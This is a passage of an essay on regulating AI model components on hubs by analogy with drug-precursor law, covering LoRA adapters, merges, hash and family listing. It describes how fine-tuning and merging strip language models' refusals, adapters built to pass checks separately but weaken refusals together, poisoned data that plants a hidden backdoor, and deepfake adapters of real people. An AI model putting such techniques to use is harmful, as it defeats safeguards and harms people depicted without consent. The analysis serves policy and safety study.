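# Regulating AI model components by what they become when combined

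## Precursor chemicals, adapters and model hubs

Precursor control laws regulate chemicals because of what people can make from them. A precursor is a chemical used to make a controlled product, such as a drug, an explosive or a chemical weapon, and it usually has lawful uses too. Phenylacetic acid, for example, is on the United Nations list of drug precursors, but it is also used to make penicillin, perfume and cleaning products. A ban would hurt the industries that depend on such chemicals, so the law allows the trade but requires dealers to register or hold a licence, check who is buying, keep records and report suspicious orders.

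Sharing AI models raises a similar problem. People download a general-purpose model from one web page and a small add-on file from another, then combine them on their own computers. Each file may have mostly harmless uses, while the combination does something neither could do alone. The websites that distribute these files might be able to borrow the precursor approach and control a component for what it can become. That depends on how the approach works for chemicals and how closely a file resembles a chemical.

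### What counts as a precursor

Lawful trade in drug precursors is far larger than unlawful trade. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), which accompanies a proposal to reform EU drug-precursor law, puts lawful use in the EU at 10.6 million tonnes a year. For 2023, member states reported about 2,100 incidents (seizures, stopped shipments and thefts) involving roughly 541 tonnes, or about one tonne for every 20,000 used lawfully. The incident total excludes whatever the authorities missed and includes some material that never passed through lawful trade, but the size of the gap explains why the rules supervise the trade rather than forbid it.

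Some precursor chemicals supply the core of the finished drug molecule, and the Commission calls these key precursors. Others only help with the manufacturing. HPRA's *Categories of precursor chemicals*, a guide from Ireland's medicines regulator, gives solvents and reagents as examples and lists acetone and hydrochloric acid. Regulators often call this second group essential chemicals, although drug makers need both groups. EU law sorts precursors by their role in drug making and by the size of the lawful trade. It puts the strictest duties on the chemicals closest to the finished drug and much lighter ones on bulk chemicals with thousands of ordinary uses.

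Traditional precursors have lawful uses, and drug makers divert them from lawful trade. Designer precursors are close chemical relatives of listed precursors, made to fall outside the list, and they have no known lawful use except research. They first appeared around 2010. By 2023 they made up about 90% of the 142.5 tonnes of key precursors seized in the EU, according to the European Commission. *Precursors* (2025), the yearly report of the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the UN drug treaties, found that fewer than 15% of the 147 chemicals involved in more than 500 reported incidents were under international control. Seizures partly reflect where police and customs officers look, and the INCB's count includes ordinary unlisted chemicals as well as designer ones. Still, drug makers plainly know how to work around a list. Regulators can more reasonably ban designer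 precursors than traditional ones, because a ban would disrupt very little lawful activity.

Several regimes apply these ideas:

- The 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking obliges its 191 parties to stop precursors from leaking out of lawful trade. Its two tables of chemicals appear, with their many trade names, in INCB's *Red List* (2025), and governments used the Board's online system to monitor more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025, according to UN News (2026).
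- The EU carries out the convention through two regulations, one for trade inside the Union and one for trade across its borders. Its list grew again in September 2026, when controls on nine more chemicals took effect after assessments by the EUDA (2026), the EU's drugs agency.
- In the United States, the Controlled Substances Act places registration, record-keeping and reporting duties on dealers in "listed chemicals".
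- For explosives, an EU regulation of 2019 restricts sales of chemicals such as ammonium nitrate, and the US Congress told the Department of Homeland Security in 2007 to regulate sales of that same chemical.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons outright but leaves industry free to use many of their precursors, subject to monitoring and inspection.

### Weights, adapters and merges

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Most weights are stored in large grids called matrices. To process a sentence or a picture, the software turns it into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. The same software behaves differently if the matrices are changed. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify.

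A base model is the model someone starts from. The most direct way to adapt it is to keep training it on new examples, which can change every weight. The result, called a fine-tune, is a complete copy of the model with different weights, so it takes up as much space as the original. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI introduced in 2020, each copy took up 350 gigabytes.

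This was the cost that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, set out to cut. Their method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the base model's weights alone and trains a small correction to them. For a single matrix W it looks like this:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W has m rows and n columns. B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, where r, called the rank, is small. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry. The constant α scales the correction. B starts as all zeros, so W′ equals W at first, and training changes only A and B.

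W holds m × n numbers, while A and B together hold r × (m + n), which is far fewer when r is small. *BLoB* (2024), a paper on a variant of LoRA, gives 4,096 by 4,096 as the size of the matrix for one of the layers in which a language model relates words to each other. That matrix contains 16,777,216 numbers, while a rank-16 correction needs 16 × 8,192 = 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Hu and colleagues corrected only some of GPT-3's matrices, at rank 4, and their file came to 35 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the size of the model. One hundred such files plus one shared base model take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred fully fine-tuned models. In their tests, the small files performed about as well as full fine-tuning, and sometimes better.

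Such a file is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a base model when a user loads the two together. (The LoRA paper uses the word only for an older method that inserts extra layers, but common usage now covers both.) An adapter does nothing by itself because it contains only corrections to the base model. A user can also compute W′ once, save the result and delete the adapter, which leaves an ordinary full-size model with no add-on file. Someone who kept the adapter can reverse the step by subtracting BA.

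A merge combines the weights of several models or adapters by arithmetic, without any training. The simplest method averages two fine-tunes of the same base model, number by number. Another adds the corrections from two adapters to a single base. Merging is common among people who work with language models, and Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that merged language models often become more popular than the models they came from. A model's lineage is the record of which models and adapters it came from. "Component" here means any file that people share for use with other files in making a working model, whether a base model, an adapter or a fine-tune that goes into a merge.

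### What a hub does and what its operator can see

People share most of these files through model hubs, websites where others can search for and download them. Hugging Face, the largest, held more than 1.5 million models in 2025. Civitai is known for image generation. An uploader creates a page, adds the weights, and can also write a description and name the parent model. Some pages are gated. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of user discussions on Hugging Face, describes how users must apply for access before they can download certain language models.

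A hub's operator can therefore inspect the uploaded files, read the uploader's description of them (the metadata) and log downloads. The metadata is sparse, and Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of image generators used to make fake pictures of real people without their consent, observes that both hubs' policies focus on content that visitors can see on the site, such as example images. An adapter with innocuous examples can still produce harmful images on a user's computer.

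Model hubs cannot see what users do with files after downloading them. A user may take a base model from one hub and an adapter from another, add a second adapter from a friend, adjust the strength of each adapter, and run the result at home. Neither hub receives any record of this. But a hub that also runs models on its own servers can log which files a customer loads together there. Chemical suppliers cannot see inside a customer's laboratory either, but they do know how much the customer bought.

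### Who has drawn the comparison

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), comes closest to this approach. It is about regulating people who modify models that others built, and an appendix covers rules for chemicals and food. Sellers of explosives precursors in the EU must verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious transactions. American makers of food additives must tell customers how to use them safely. European food businesses must know whom they bought from and sold to. Williams and colleagues suggest that similar rules for AI could have model providers vet or license people who want to make significant modifications, report suspicious activity and set safe operating limits. Those who modify a model could have to keep a record of the original and of what they changed.

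The supplier in this version is the company that built the base model. This works for a company that keeps its weights on its own servers and can refuse customers. Once the weights are open, the company may never deal with the people who modify them, and a model hub often supplies the files. Williams and colleagues list model hubs among the actors whose regulation needs further work.

Other writers have used arms-control treaties as models for regulating hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) draws on the Chemical Weapons Convention, including its handling of precursors with civilian uses, to propose rules for the computing power behind AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) draws on nuclear inspections for the same purpose. This approach suits hardware better because officials can count chips and inspect buildings. A search of recent preprints found no fuller proposal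 for a precursor regime that covers adapters, fine-tunes and merges.

### The correspondence

A first attempt at matching the two worlds looks like this.

| AI | Chemicals | What they share | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Core precursor | The product cannot exist without it | A base model has a far wider range of lawful uses |
| Adapter | Reagent | Someone adds it to bring about a change | The adapter's numbers remain in the product |
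| Merge | Mixture | Several inputs end up in one item | The inputs are usually impossible to separate again |
| Hub | Distributor | It stores items and supplies them to strangers | A hub gives out copies and keeps the original |

Comparing base models to core precursors causes the most trouble. EU drug law puts the chemicals nearest to the drug in its strictest category and those with the widest lawful use in a lighter one, so the strictest rules disrupt relatively little trade. A base model is both the core of the product and the component with the most lawful users. Copying the chemical categories directly would therefore put the heaviest duties on the file that the most people need.

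Adapters can be much narrower. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined the bounties that Civitai users offer for files made to order. Most asked for LoRA adapters, and the uses included pictures of specific real people and explicit content. An adapter whose only function is to put one named person into sexual images without consent resembles a designer precursor more than a reagent, since it is purpose-made and has no lawful trade to protect. An adapter that imitates watercolour painting does have lawful uses, though the two files may have the same size and format. A component's mathematical role in the combined model is therefore a poor guide to how strictly it should be treated.

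EU law controls a mixture containing a listed chemical if people can easily use that chemical or extract it by practical means. The European Commission reports that national authorities disagree about which mixtures this covers. The extraction test has little bearing on merged models, because nobody can recover two unknown models from their average. The "use" test would matter more, because what one model contributed may still work inside the merge even though it can't be extracted.

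### Where files differ from chemicals

Model files are easy to copy, so deleting one from a hub does less to limit supply than seizing a drum of precursor chemical. Every copy that people have already downloaded survives, and some are immediately put back online. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored to harmful services, describes CivArchive, a site that began as a way to preserve models that Civitai and other hubs had removed. By following the site's links to backup copies, the researchers collected 3,820 distinct files in 942 Hugging Face repositories, all from 424 accounts.

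Quantity thresholds, a standard tool of chemical control, also have no obvious equivalent for model files, which can be reused indefinitely. A drug maker needs fresh chemicals for every batch, so the quantity it buys reflects how much it makes. A seller can notice an order that is too large for the customer's business, and officials can estimate from drug consumption how many tonnes of precursor the makers must have obtained. With an adapter, one download is enough to make a single picture or a million, and the hub's log looks the same in either case.

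Finally, anyone with suitable data and modest computing power can remake most components. If a hub takes down an adapter, its maker can train a slightly different one. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) noted that people could adapt even the largest models on ordinary hardware once they had the weights. Similarly, Williams and colleagues point out that rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing would not cover changes that need little computing but still raise the risk, such as a small amount of fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. Chemical regulators face a slower form of the problem. Adding a substance to the EU list can easily take a year, by the Commission's account, and traffickers need less time to develop a replacement. But they still need a laboratory, raw materials and a way to move the product across a border.

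Base models are the exception because training one from scratch takes large amounts of specialised hardware, so a person who loses access to one cannot simply make another. That scarcity would give a regulator some control, but mostly before publication, because an open-weight model is as easy to copy as any other file. Withholding the weights also carries risk. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that closing access, on its own, moves the security problem into places that are harder to see and govern.

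## How combining components changes a model

Regulating a component for what it can become makes sense only if combining components can produce harm that the separate files do not show. Chemists regularly see stable substances react with each other. It is less obvious that two harmless files could make a harmful model, because the software just adds their weights together.

How a component changes a model depends on the kind of component. Some adapters remove a language model's refusals, some add a dangerous skill, and some image adapters reproduce a real person's likeness. There may also be sets of files that do harm only when someone loads them together.

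### Why testing the parts is not enough

Suppose a user loads two adapters, which add corrections C and D to the same matrix W in the base model. The model then multiplies its input x by the sum of all three:

(W + C + D)x = Wx + Cx + Dx

Each adapter contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present. If a model were a single matrix, anyone could test the adapters separately and add the results.

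But models have many layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Suppose the first adapter changes only layer one and the second changes only layer two:

(W₂ + D)(W₁ + C)x = W₂W₁x + W₂Cx + DW₁x + DCx

The last term, DCx, appears only when a user loads both adapters, so no test of either one alone can reveal it. For example, if W₁ and W₂ are both 1 and C and D are both 2, the base model turns an input of 1 into 1, and either adapter alone turns it into 3. Adding the two changes to the base output predicts 5 for the pair, but the pair gives 9.

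Models also apply a non-linear function between layers. A simple one replaces every negative number with zero. Suppose the base model produces −3 at some point in the network, which becomes 0, and two adapters each add 2 there. With either one loaded, the total is −1, which also becomes 0. With both loaded, the total is +1, which passes to the next layer. Someone who tested the adapters one at a time would have seen no change. Corrections can also cancel each other, so a component that does harm by itself may do none in a merge.

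Combining components can produce surprises, but they needn't be common. People merge models because skills usually survive the process, and testing each part still provides useful evidence. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two AI agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it together. The proof is about lists of capabilities rather than weights, and it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

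### Safeguards lost by accident

Developers of open-weight language models usually train them to refuse harmful requests. By 2023, researchers had found that further training on harmless data could weaken those refusals. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) measured the effect in two popular models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In both, refusals weakened most after training on reasoning and medical assistance, which are ordinary uses of a model.

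More recent work has found the same thing. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on school maths problems, on sentiment classification and on computer code. Both models then complied with more harmful requests, and the problem grew worse when the researchers mixed harmful examples into the data. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier studies that found the choice of harmless examples matters. Research reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to do the most damage.

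No explanation is settled, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sets out several. Refusal seems to depend heavily on the first few words of a reply and on a small share of the weights, so a slight change in the wrong place can have a large effect. A model may also drift back towards what it learned in its first, much larger round of training. Filters for toxic text do not catch these examples because they contain nothing toxic. A hub could therefore read every line of a fine-tune's training data and still pass a model that had lost its safeguards.

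Merging experiments show more clearly how much the result depends on the other component. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merged models from three base models. They combined each base with either a harmless maths adapter or a public fine-tune whose refusals had been removed, using four merging methods at five strengths. Each merged model received 400 harmful requests, and a reply counted as harmful only if two separate AI judges agreed that it was. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful reply.

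| Base model | Before merging | With the maths adapter | With the uncensored fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | As low as 9% | Up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | As low as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | Between 51% and 65% | Between 51% and 65% |

The maths adapter did not weaken refusals in Qwen or Llama. It seemed to strengthen them, but Ma and colleagues traced most of that gain to how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. On Mistral, which refused only about half of the requests to begin with, the adapter weakened refusals about as much as the uncensored fine-tune did. The choice of merging method made little difference, with all four giving results within 3.5 percentage points of each other.

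These models are small, and the experiment covered only two added skills. Even so, because the loss appears only when the adapter and base model are combined, a hub could not honestly label a maths adapter "safe" without naming the base model it was tested with.

Merging can also repair damage from fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs* found that merging a fine-tuned model with the original often preserved both the new skill and the original's safety, although it did not help with some categories of harmful request.

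It is much harder to tell how many models on hubs have lost safeguards this way. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) comes closer to everyday practice by testing models that people had published on Hugging Face, nine from one family and five from another. The paper chose them for variety and included some with deliberately weakened safeguards, so its sample cannot give a rate for ordinary fine-tunes. The laboratory results suggest that accidental loss is widespread, but the evidence does not yet support a percentage.

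### Adapters that remove refusals

People also remove refusals on purpose and on a large scale. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored language models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. Makers published about 89 originals a month until late 2025, when a new program automated most of the work. The rate then rose to about 338 a month.

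These totals cover full models as well as adapters, and an AI classifier did the sorting. They count pages on the site, so there are fewer distinct sets of weights.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), arrived at a much larger figure because it counted any model without proper safeguards, even one that had never had them. It identified 11,598 uncensored models among 17,104 on Hugging Face. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had more than 19 million downloads. Its developer released it without moderation, so a rule aimed at adapters that remove refusals would not cover it.

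In this case, the base model already contains the dangerous knowledge, and the adapter makes the model willing to share it. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) offers some support for separating willingness from knowledge. The paper blended Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, in steps, each with an earlier version of itself that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the level of the earlier version, between 43% and 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely moved, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%.

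The same paper argues that a blend of this kind is always at least as safe as the earlier version, which anyone can already download. That fits the two models tested, but it is too strong as a general claim, because the arithmetic above shows that a combination can behave in ways that neither part does.

A hub can often spot these components by name. 10a Labs found its models largely by searching for words such as "uncensored" in several languages. This works because makers want users to find their models. To detect a harmful adapter with a bland name, the hub's operator would have to load it with its base model, ask harmful questions, and compare the replies with those of the base model alone.

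A regulator would have to decide what it proves when a model stops refusing requests. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used uncensored models and classed 25% as explicitly malicious. It called the rest ambiguous because people could use them for lawful or harmful ends.

### Adapters that add a dangerous skill

An adapter can also give a model a harmful ability that it lacked. Unlike in the previous case, the base model would fail at the task even if it did not refuse.

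*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists added capabilities among the main risks of open weights and cites the discovery of models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Training data also provides evidence of this risk. Lin and colleagues distinguish data that teaches a model to produce malicious content from data that merely leaves out refusals. 10a Labs found 178 malicious datasets on Hugging Face.

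There is evidence that some components add a real skill, but it is not known how many do. Suppose a model refuses to write malicious code, then writes it after someone attaches an adapter. The adapter may have taught the model to write the code, or it may only have stopped the model from refusing. To find out, a tester would need to compare the result with a version of the same base model that doesn't refuse but has had no new training. The hub surveys did not do this on a large scale, so many of the "malicious" components may only remove refusals.

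This uncertainty will matter more if developers get better at keeping dangerous knowledge out of base models. One approach is to filter it from the training data. Casper and colleagues report that several studies found filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, while another found it ineffective in a test involving gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The effects appear to last longer when developers remove a whole scientific field than when they remove a niche topic. It is still unclear how well filtering can work for subjects such as hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

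If filtering works, the base model will pass a safety test and the adapter will supply the missing capability. The adapter would then be much more like a chemical precursor than one that removes refusals, because the base model could not cause the harm without it. An operator with access to the adapter's training data might recognise the danger from the adapter alone. Otherwise, it would have to test the two together.

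### Adapters that reproduce a real person

Researchers have better data on image adapters that imitate real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai up to December 2024. Users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times, and 80% were LoRA adapters. The paper also examined a separate set of 15,349 popular image models on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of these targeted identifiable people, and 96% of the targets were women.

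Some of the people were barely public figures. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models carried tags referring to Instagram, and one subject had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Making such an adapter can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

A more recent count looks much lower. *Monet* found 23,947 image models advertised for harmful purposes on eight hubs as of 31 May 2026. Nearly all of them, 22,806, were LoRA adapters, but only 935 were in the category for real-person likenesses and deepfakes.

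The earlier count of 34,439 and the later count of 935 do not show a decline. *Monet* searched for 99 terms taken from the hubs' rules on harmful content, and such a search could easily miss an adapter listed only under an actress's name. It also counted each version and copy separately.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that make fake intimate images, recorded a brief jump in the sharing of tools on the message board 4chan in July and August 2025.

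An operator can usually tell whose likeness an adapter produces by looking at its name or example pictures. If not, a few test images made with a compatible base model should be enough. But whether a picture is sexual depends on the base model and on what the user types. The request for an adapter may not look sexual either. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* identified 323 requests for deepfakes of real people among 4,847 bounties on Civitai, and 299 of those requests had no example image that the site rated as adult.

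The base models contribute a good deal of the harm. *Monet* compared 170 of its specialised models with 18 of the base models they were built on, using an AI judge that scored pictures from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The base models averaged 3.07. The specialised models averaged 3.42 on the kind of content they were made for, and about the same as the base models across all prompts. These scores cover every category from gore to nudity and measure how harmful a picture looks, so they don't capture what an adapter adds to a deepfake, which is a particular person's face.

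Some tools can undress a person in a picture without an adapter for that person. The campaign group AI Forensics tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). A hub could therefore remove every adapter of a named person and still host tools that can make such pictures.

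Inspecting a model's weights cannot establish whether the person it depicts consented. *Deepfakes on Demand* found no mention of the subject's consent in any of the model descriptions it examined.

### Parts that are harmful only together

A precursor regime seems best suited to the last kind, since there is nothing wrong with any of the files by themselves. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, cited research that combined a model trained on a language with one trained on a task, producing a model that could do the task in that language. They warned that people could share the cost of building capable models this way, and that safety testers might struggle to keep up. They also called combining several expert-level models highly speculative.

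Ding's *Colluding LoRA* (March 2026) found that someone can deliberately build adapters that pass checks individually but weaken a model's refusals when combined. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that merged models may behave unsafely in ways that their parts did not, and that nobody can test every input. Researchers have reported similar failures among the add-on skills of AI agents.

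Training data can interact in much the same way. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data with little effect of its own can create a hidden backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue, when combined with clean data. In one harmless demonstration, a model trained only on the poisoned examples never answered in German, but a model trained on the same examples plus a large amount of clean data gave 72% of its answers in German when the cue was present. An auditor who tested only the poisoned data would have passed it. The experiment combined datasets before training rather than finished components, so it supports the general worry about checking things in isolation but does not show that adapters behave the same way.

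Sets of innocent-looking files designed to cause harm together are known only from laboratories. The surveys of Hugging Face and Civitai describe thousands of uncensored models and deepfake adapters, but no such sets. This is weak evidence that none exist there, because the surveys relied mostly on names, descriptions and declared parentage, which would not reveal a well-made set. For now, a hub still has far more reason to expect accidental harm, as when a user adds a harmless maths adapter to a model whose safeguards were already weak.

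## Listing inputs one by one, by family or by function

A hub's operator must decide which files a rule covers before acting on components that do harm together, whether by accident or by design. Chemical regulators make this kind of decision with lists. Trading in a listed substance brings legal duties that usually do not apply to unlisted ones, so how each entry describes its substance matters a great deal.

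### How a chemical gets onto a list

Under Article 12 of the 1988 UN convention, any member government or the INCB can propose a substance by sending its evidence to the UN Secretary-General. The INCB can recommend listing only if it finds that illicit drug makers frequently use the substance and that their output causes health or social problems serious enough to warrant international action. It must also consider how widely the substance is used lawfully, and how easily lawful users and illicit drug makers could each switch to alternatives. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 governments, must accept the INCB's scientific findings but decides by a two-thirds majority whether to list the substance. Controls take full effect 180 days after the UN notifies governments.

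The convention lists chemicals in two tables, but Article 12 gives no separate test for each. In practice, Table I contains most of the chemicals that supply the core of a drug, along with some critical reagents. Table II contains mainly solvents and acids. Other regimes sort their chemicals similarly.

| List | Role in the product | Lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| UN Table I | Mostly core chemicals, plus critical reagents | Ranges from large to none |
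| UN Table II | Mostly solvents and acids | Very wide |
| EU Category 1 | Core of the drug | Some, or none for designer precursors |
| EU Category 2 | Less sensitive than Category 1 | Substantial |
| EU Category 3 | Bulk chemicals that help with manufacturing | Very wide |
| EU Category 4 | Medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, in trade outside the EU | Medical |
| US List I | Important to making a controlled drug | Not part of the definition |
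| US List II | Used in making a controlled drug | Not part of the definition |
| Chemical weapons Schedule 1 | The weapons and their closest precursors | Little or none |
| Chemical weapons Schedule 2 | Significant risk as a weapon or precursor | No large-scale commercial production |
| Chemical weapons Schedule 3 | Past weapons and other important precursors | May be made in large commercial quantities |

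All of these regimes consider how important a chemical is to the product, and most weigh that against its lawful use. The American definitions mention only importance. Exemptions and minimum quantities account for lawful trade later.

The two considerations usually agree, because chemicals close to the finished product tend to have few other uses. Acetic anhydride is a harder case, since illicit drug makers depend on it and industry uses it in bulk. The UN, the EU and the United States disagree about how strictly to treat it. The UN moved it from Table II to Table I in 2001. The EU has it in Category 2A, the part of Category 2 for substances at higher risk of diversion, and the United States has it on List II.

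### Why single entries fall behind

The EU updates its lists through delegated regulations, which the European Commission can adopt itself unless Parliament or the member governments object. The Commission publishes a draft for comment, notifies trading partners and then allows two months for objections, so a listing can easily take a year. The nine chemicals that came under control in September 2026 took roughly that long. The EUDA assessed them in 2025, and the regulation appeared in April 2026. Eight of the nine are linked to four synthetic cathinones, a group of stimulant drugs, and the ninth to amphetamine.

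Drug makers can find a substitute in less time than that. BMK, an amphetamine precursor also used in fragrances and flavourings, has been on the EU list since the 1990s. Makers turned to a close relative, APAAN, which the EU listed in late 2013. Seizures of APAAN then dropped, but by 2018 another relative, APAA, had replaced it. According to the European Commission, makers expected the EU to list APAA and quickly moved on to a third, MAPA. The EU listed APAA and MAPA in 2020, EAPA in 2022 and DEPAPD in 2023, but its list still lagged behind the substitutes makers were using.

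The yearly totals show the same pattern, though less neatly. Authorities in the EU seized 53.4 tonnes of designer precursors in 2013, 7.2 tonnes in 2015 and 70.3 tonnes in 2018. The total fell to 16.6 tonnes in 2021, after the listings of 2020, then rose to 131.1 tonnes in 2023, about 90% of all key precursors seized that year, according to the European Commission. Listing cannot account for every swing. The listing of APAAN, for example, does not explain why seizures of traditional key precursors fell from 37.3 tonnes in 2013 to 3.4 tonnes in 2014.

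Listing a precursor sooner seems to help. Two precursors of MDMA, the drug in ecstasy, first appeared in 2013, but the EU did not list them until late 2020. Authorities had been seizing about 8,000 kilograms a year, which fell to 51 kilograms by 2023. EAPA had less time to become established. Authorities first seized it in 2020, the EU listed it two years later, and nobody reported a seizure in 2023. A fall in seizures may only mean that makers have switched to another chemical, but each switch takes them time and requires a new supplier.

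Part of the delay comes before the legal process begins, and for some substances it takes longer to notice the problem than to legislate about it. The European Commission estimates that an urgent procedure would save three months, while reporting seizures as they happen would reveal a new substance 4 to 18 months earlier.

### Families and formulas

One answer is to list substances that drug makers have not used yet. A family entry names a base substance and a class of its derivatives, often with a limit such as a maximum number of carbon atoms. A structural formula describes a shared core and the groups of atoms that can attach to it at each position. Any substance that fits the formula is on the list, even if nobody has made or named it.

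The Chemical Weapons Convention has listed some chemicals by family since governments signed it in 1993. One entry in Schedule 2 covers a broad group of phosphorus compounds and exempts one pesticide, fonofos, by name. The European Commission found that countries take several approaches to drug precursors. Argentina lists phenylacetic acid together with all its salts and esters. Mexico also controls the acid's derivatives, but names each one to avoid loopholes. Canada adds "derivatives and analogues" to many of its entries without limiting which ones. No country was listing drug precursors by formula, although two EU member states had listed new recreational drugs that way.

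Experts from the EUDA, the European Commission's research centre, customs laboratories, Belgium and the Netherlands compared the three methods on a list of about 110 possible designer precursors. Naming the substances individually covered exactly those on the list. Family entries missed 18 of them and brought in 56 others by the Commission's total, or 63 by the sum of the separate entries. A formula missed only 6 and brought in 73 others. Nearly half of those 73 came from a single line that allowed chains of up to seven carbon atoms, so a small increase in one limit can lengthen a list considerably.

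Many of the additional substances have no known lawful use, so not all of them are false positives. But the experts could not find a sensible limit for some families, and concluded that one broad group would inevitably include substances with lawful uses. A formula is unambiguous, since a substance either fits it or doesn't, but including a few oddly shaped substances would make it far too complicated, so the experts left six out.

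Broad entries also take companies longer to check against their catalogues. Firms that the European Commission consulted said the check takes 1 to 2 hours per substance when the entry gives a registry number, and 7 to 12 hours when it gives only a family or formula, because someone with chemical training has to do the work. The Commission preferred a moderate list of 100 to 200 substances to a wide one of 300 to 400.

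It estimated the one-off cost of checking at €7.7 million for the moderate list and €20.5 million for the wide one. Those figures assume 1,200 companies, labour at €35.65 an hour and 1.5 hours per substance, which implies 120 substances on the moderate list and 320 on the wide one. But 1.5 hours is the time for a substance with a registry number. At 7 to 12 hours per substance, the moderate list would cost between €36 million and €62 million. The European Commission reasons that companies can check related substances together and use software to search a catalogue by chemical structure. This is plausible for large firms, but small ones are less likely to have the software.

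The national authorities that would enforce the lists were also cautious. Only 6 of 27 wanted to extend this kind of listing as far as possible, while 13 wanted a limited extension or none. They worried that officials could not enforce an entry unless it clearly identified the substance. Border officers often identify chemicals with a handheld device that compares a sample with a library of known ones, and a substance that nobody has seen before will not be in it.

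The UN took a step in this direction in March 2024, when its Commission on Narcotic Drugs added seven derivatives of one precursor and eight of another to Table I, although most had never appeared in a seizure. The European Commission, which had listed the substances for the EU that January, acknowledges that they did not meet the convention's requirement for evidence of use. Every member of the UN commission still voted in favour. The vote settled the matter politically, but Article 12 still requires frequent use, and a government could cite it to oppose a future listing.

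### The pending EU regulation

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the EU's two current regulations on drug precursors with a single one. It would ban designer precursors, with exceptions for legitimate work such as research, and allow substances to be listed by family or formula. In *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Bąkowski (2026) attributes the reform partly to the difficulties of listing substances individually.

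The proposal is not yet law. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an advisory body, adopted its opinion in April by 195 votes with one abstention. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reported on 4 November that two parliamentary committees had backed the draft by 85 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. They voted to open talks with EU governments if nobody objected at the plenary session of 11–12 November, but talks cannot begin until the governments agree on their own position.

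The committees also want to let a member state temporarily restrict a new substance that poses a serious or imminent threat. The European Commission would then have three months to assess whether the whole EU should act. This would let regulators list a substance provisionally without waiting for the slower process of permanent listing.

### Listing files by hash

For a model hub, the nearest equivalent to naming a single chemical is listing a file by its hash, a short string of characters that software computes from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one number in a file changes its hash. A hub can automatically compare every upload with its list, so it avoids the hours of work that a chemical company has to do.

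This method catches almost no harmless files, because two different files are so unlikely to match by accident that an operator can ignore the possibility. The main risk is that someone lists a harmless file by mistake. The method works well for finding exact copies of files that the hub has already removed, such as the copies that CivArchive helps people locate.

A list of hashes is also the easiest to escape. Saving the same weights in another format changes the hash, and people often do this for ordinary reasons. Among the uncensored language models that 10a Labs counted, compressed copies outnumbered originals by more than two to one. A list containing only the originals' hashes would miss all of those copies.

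An operator could do somewhat better by comparing what the files do to the base model. Two LoRA files can contain different numbers but produce the same correction, because only the product BA affects the base model. Comparing these products would identify some copies that a hash misses, but not an adapter that someone trained separately for the same purpose, since its correction could be quite different.

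Speed matters even more here than for chemicals. At the rate 10a Labs recorded in early 2026, a process that took a year would fall about 4,000 uncensored models behind. A hub can update its own list within minutes because it does not have to consult governments. But it may list files hastily, with no equivalent of the INCB to examine the evidence first.

### Listing files by lineage

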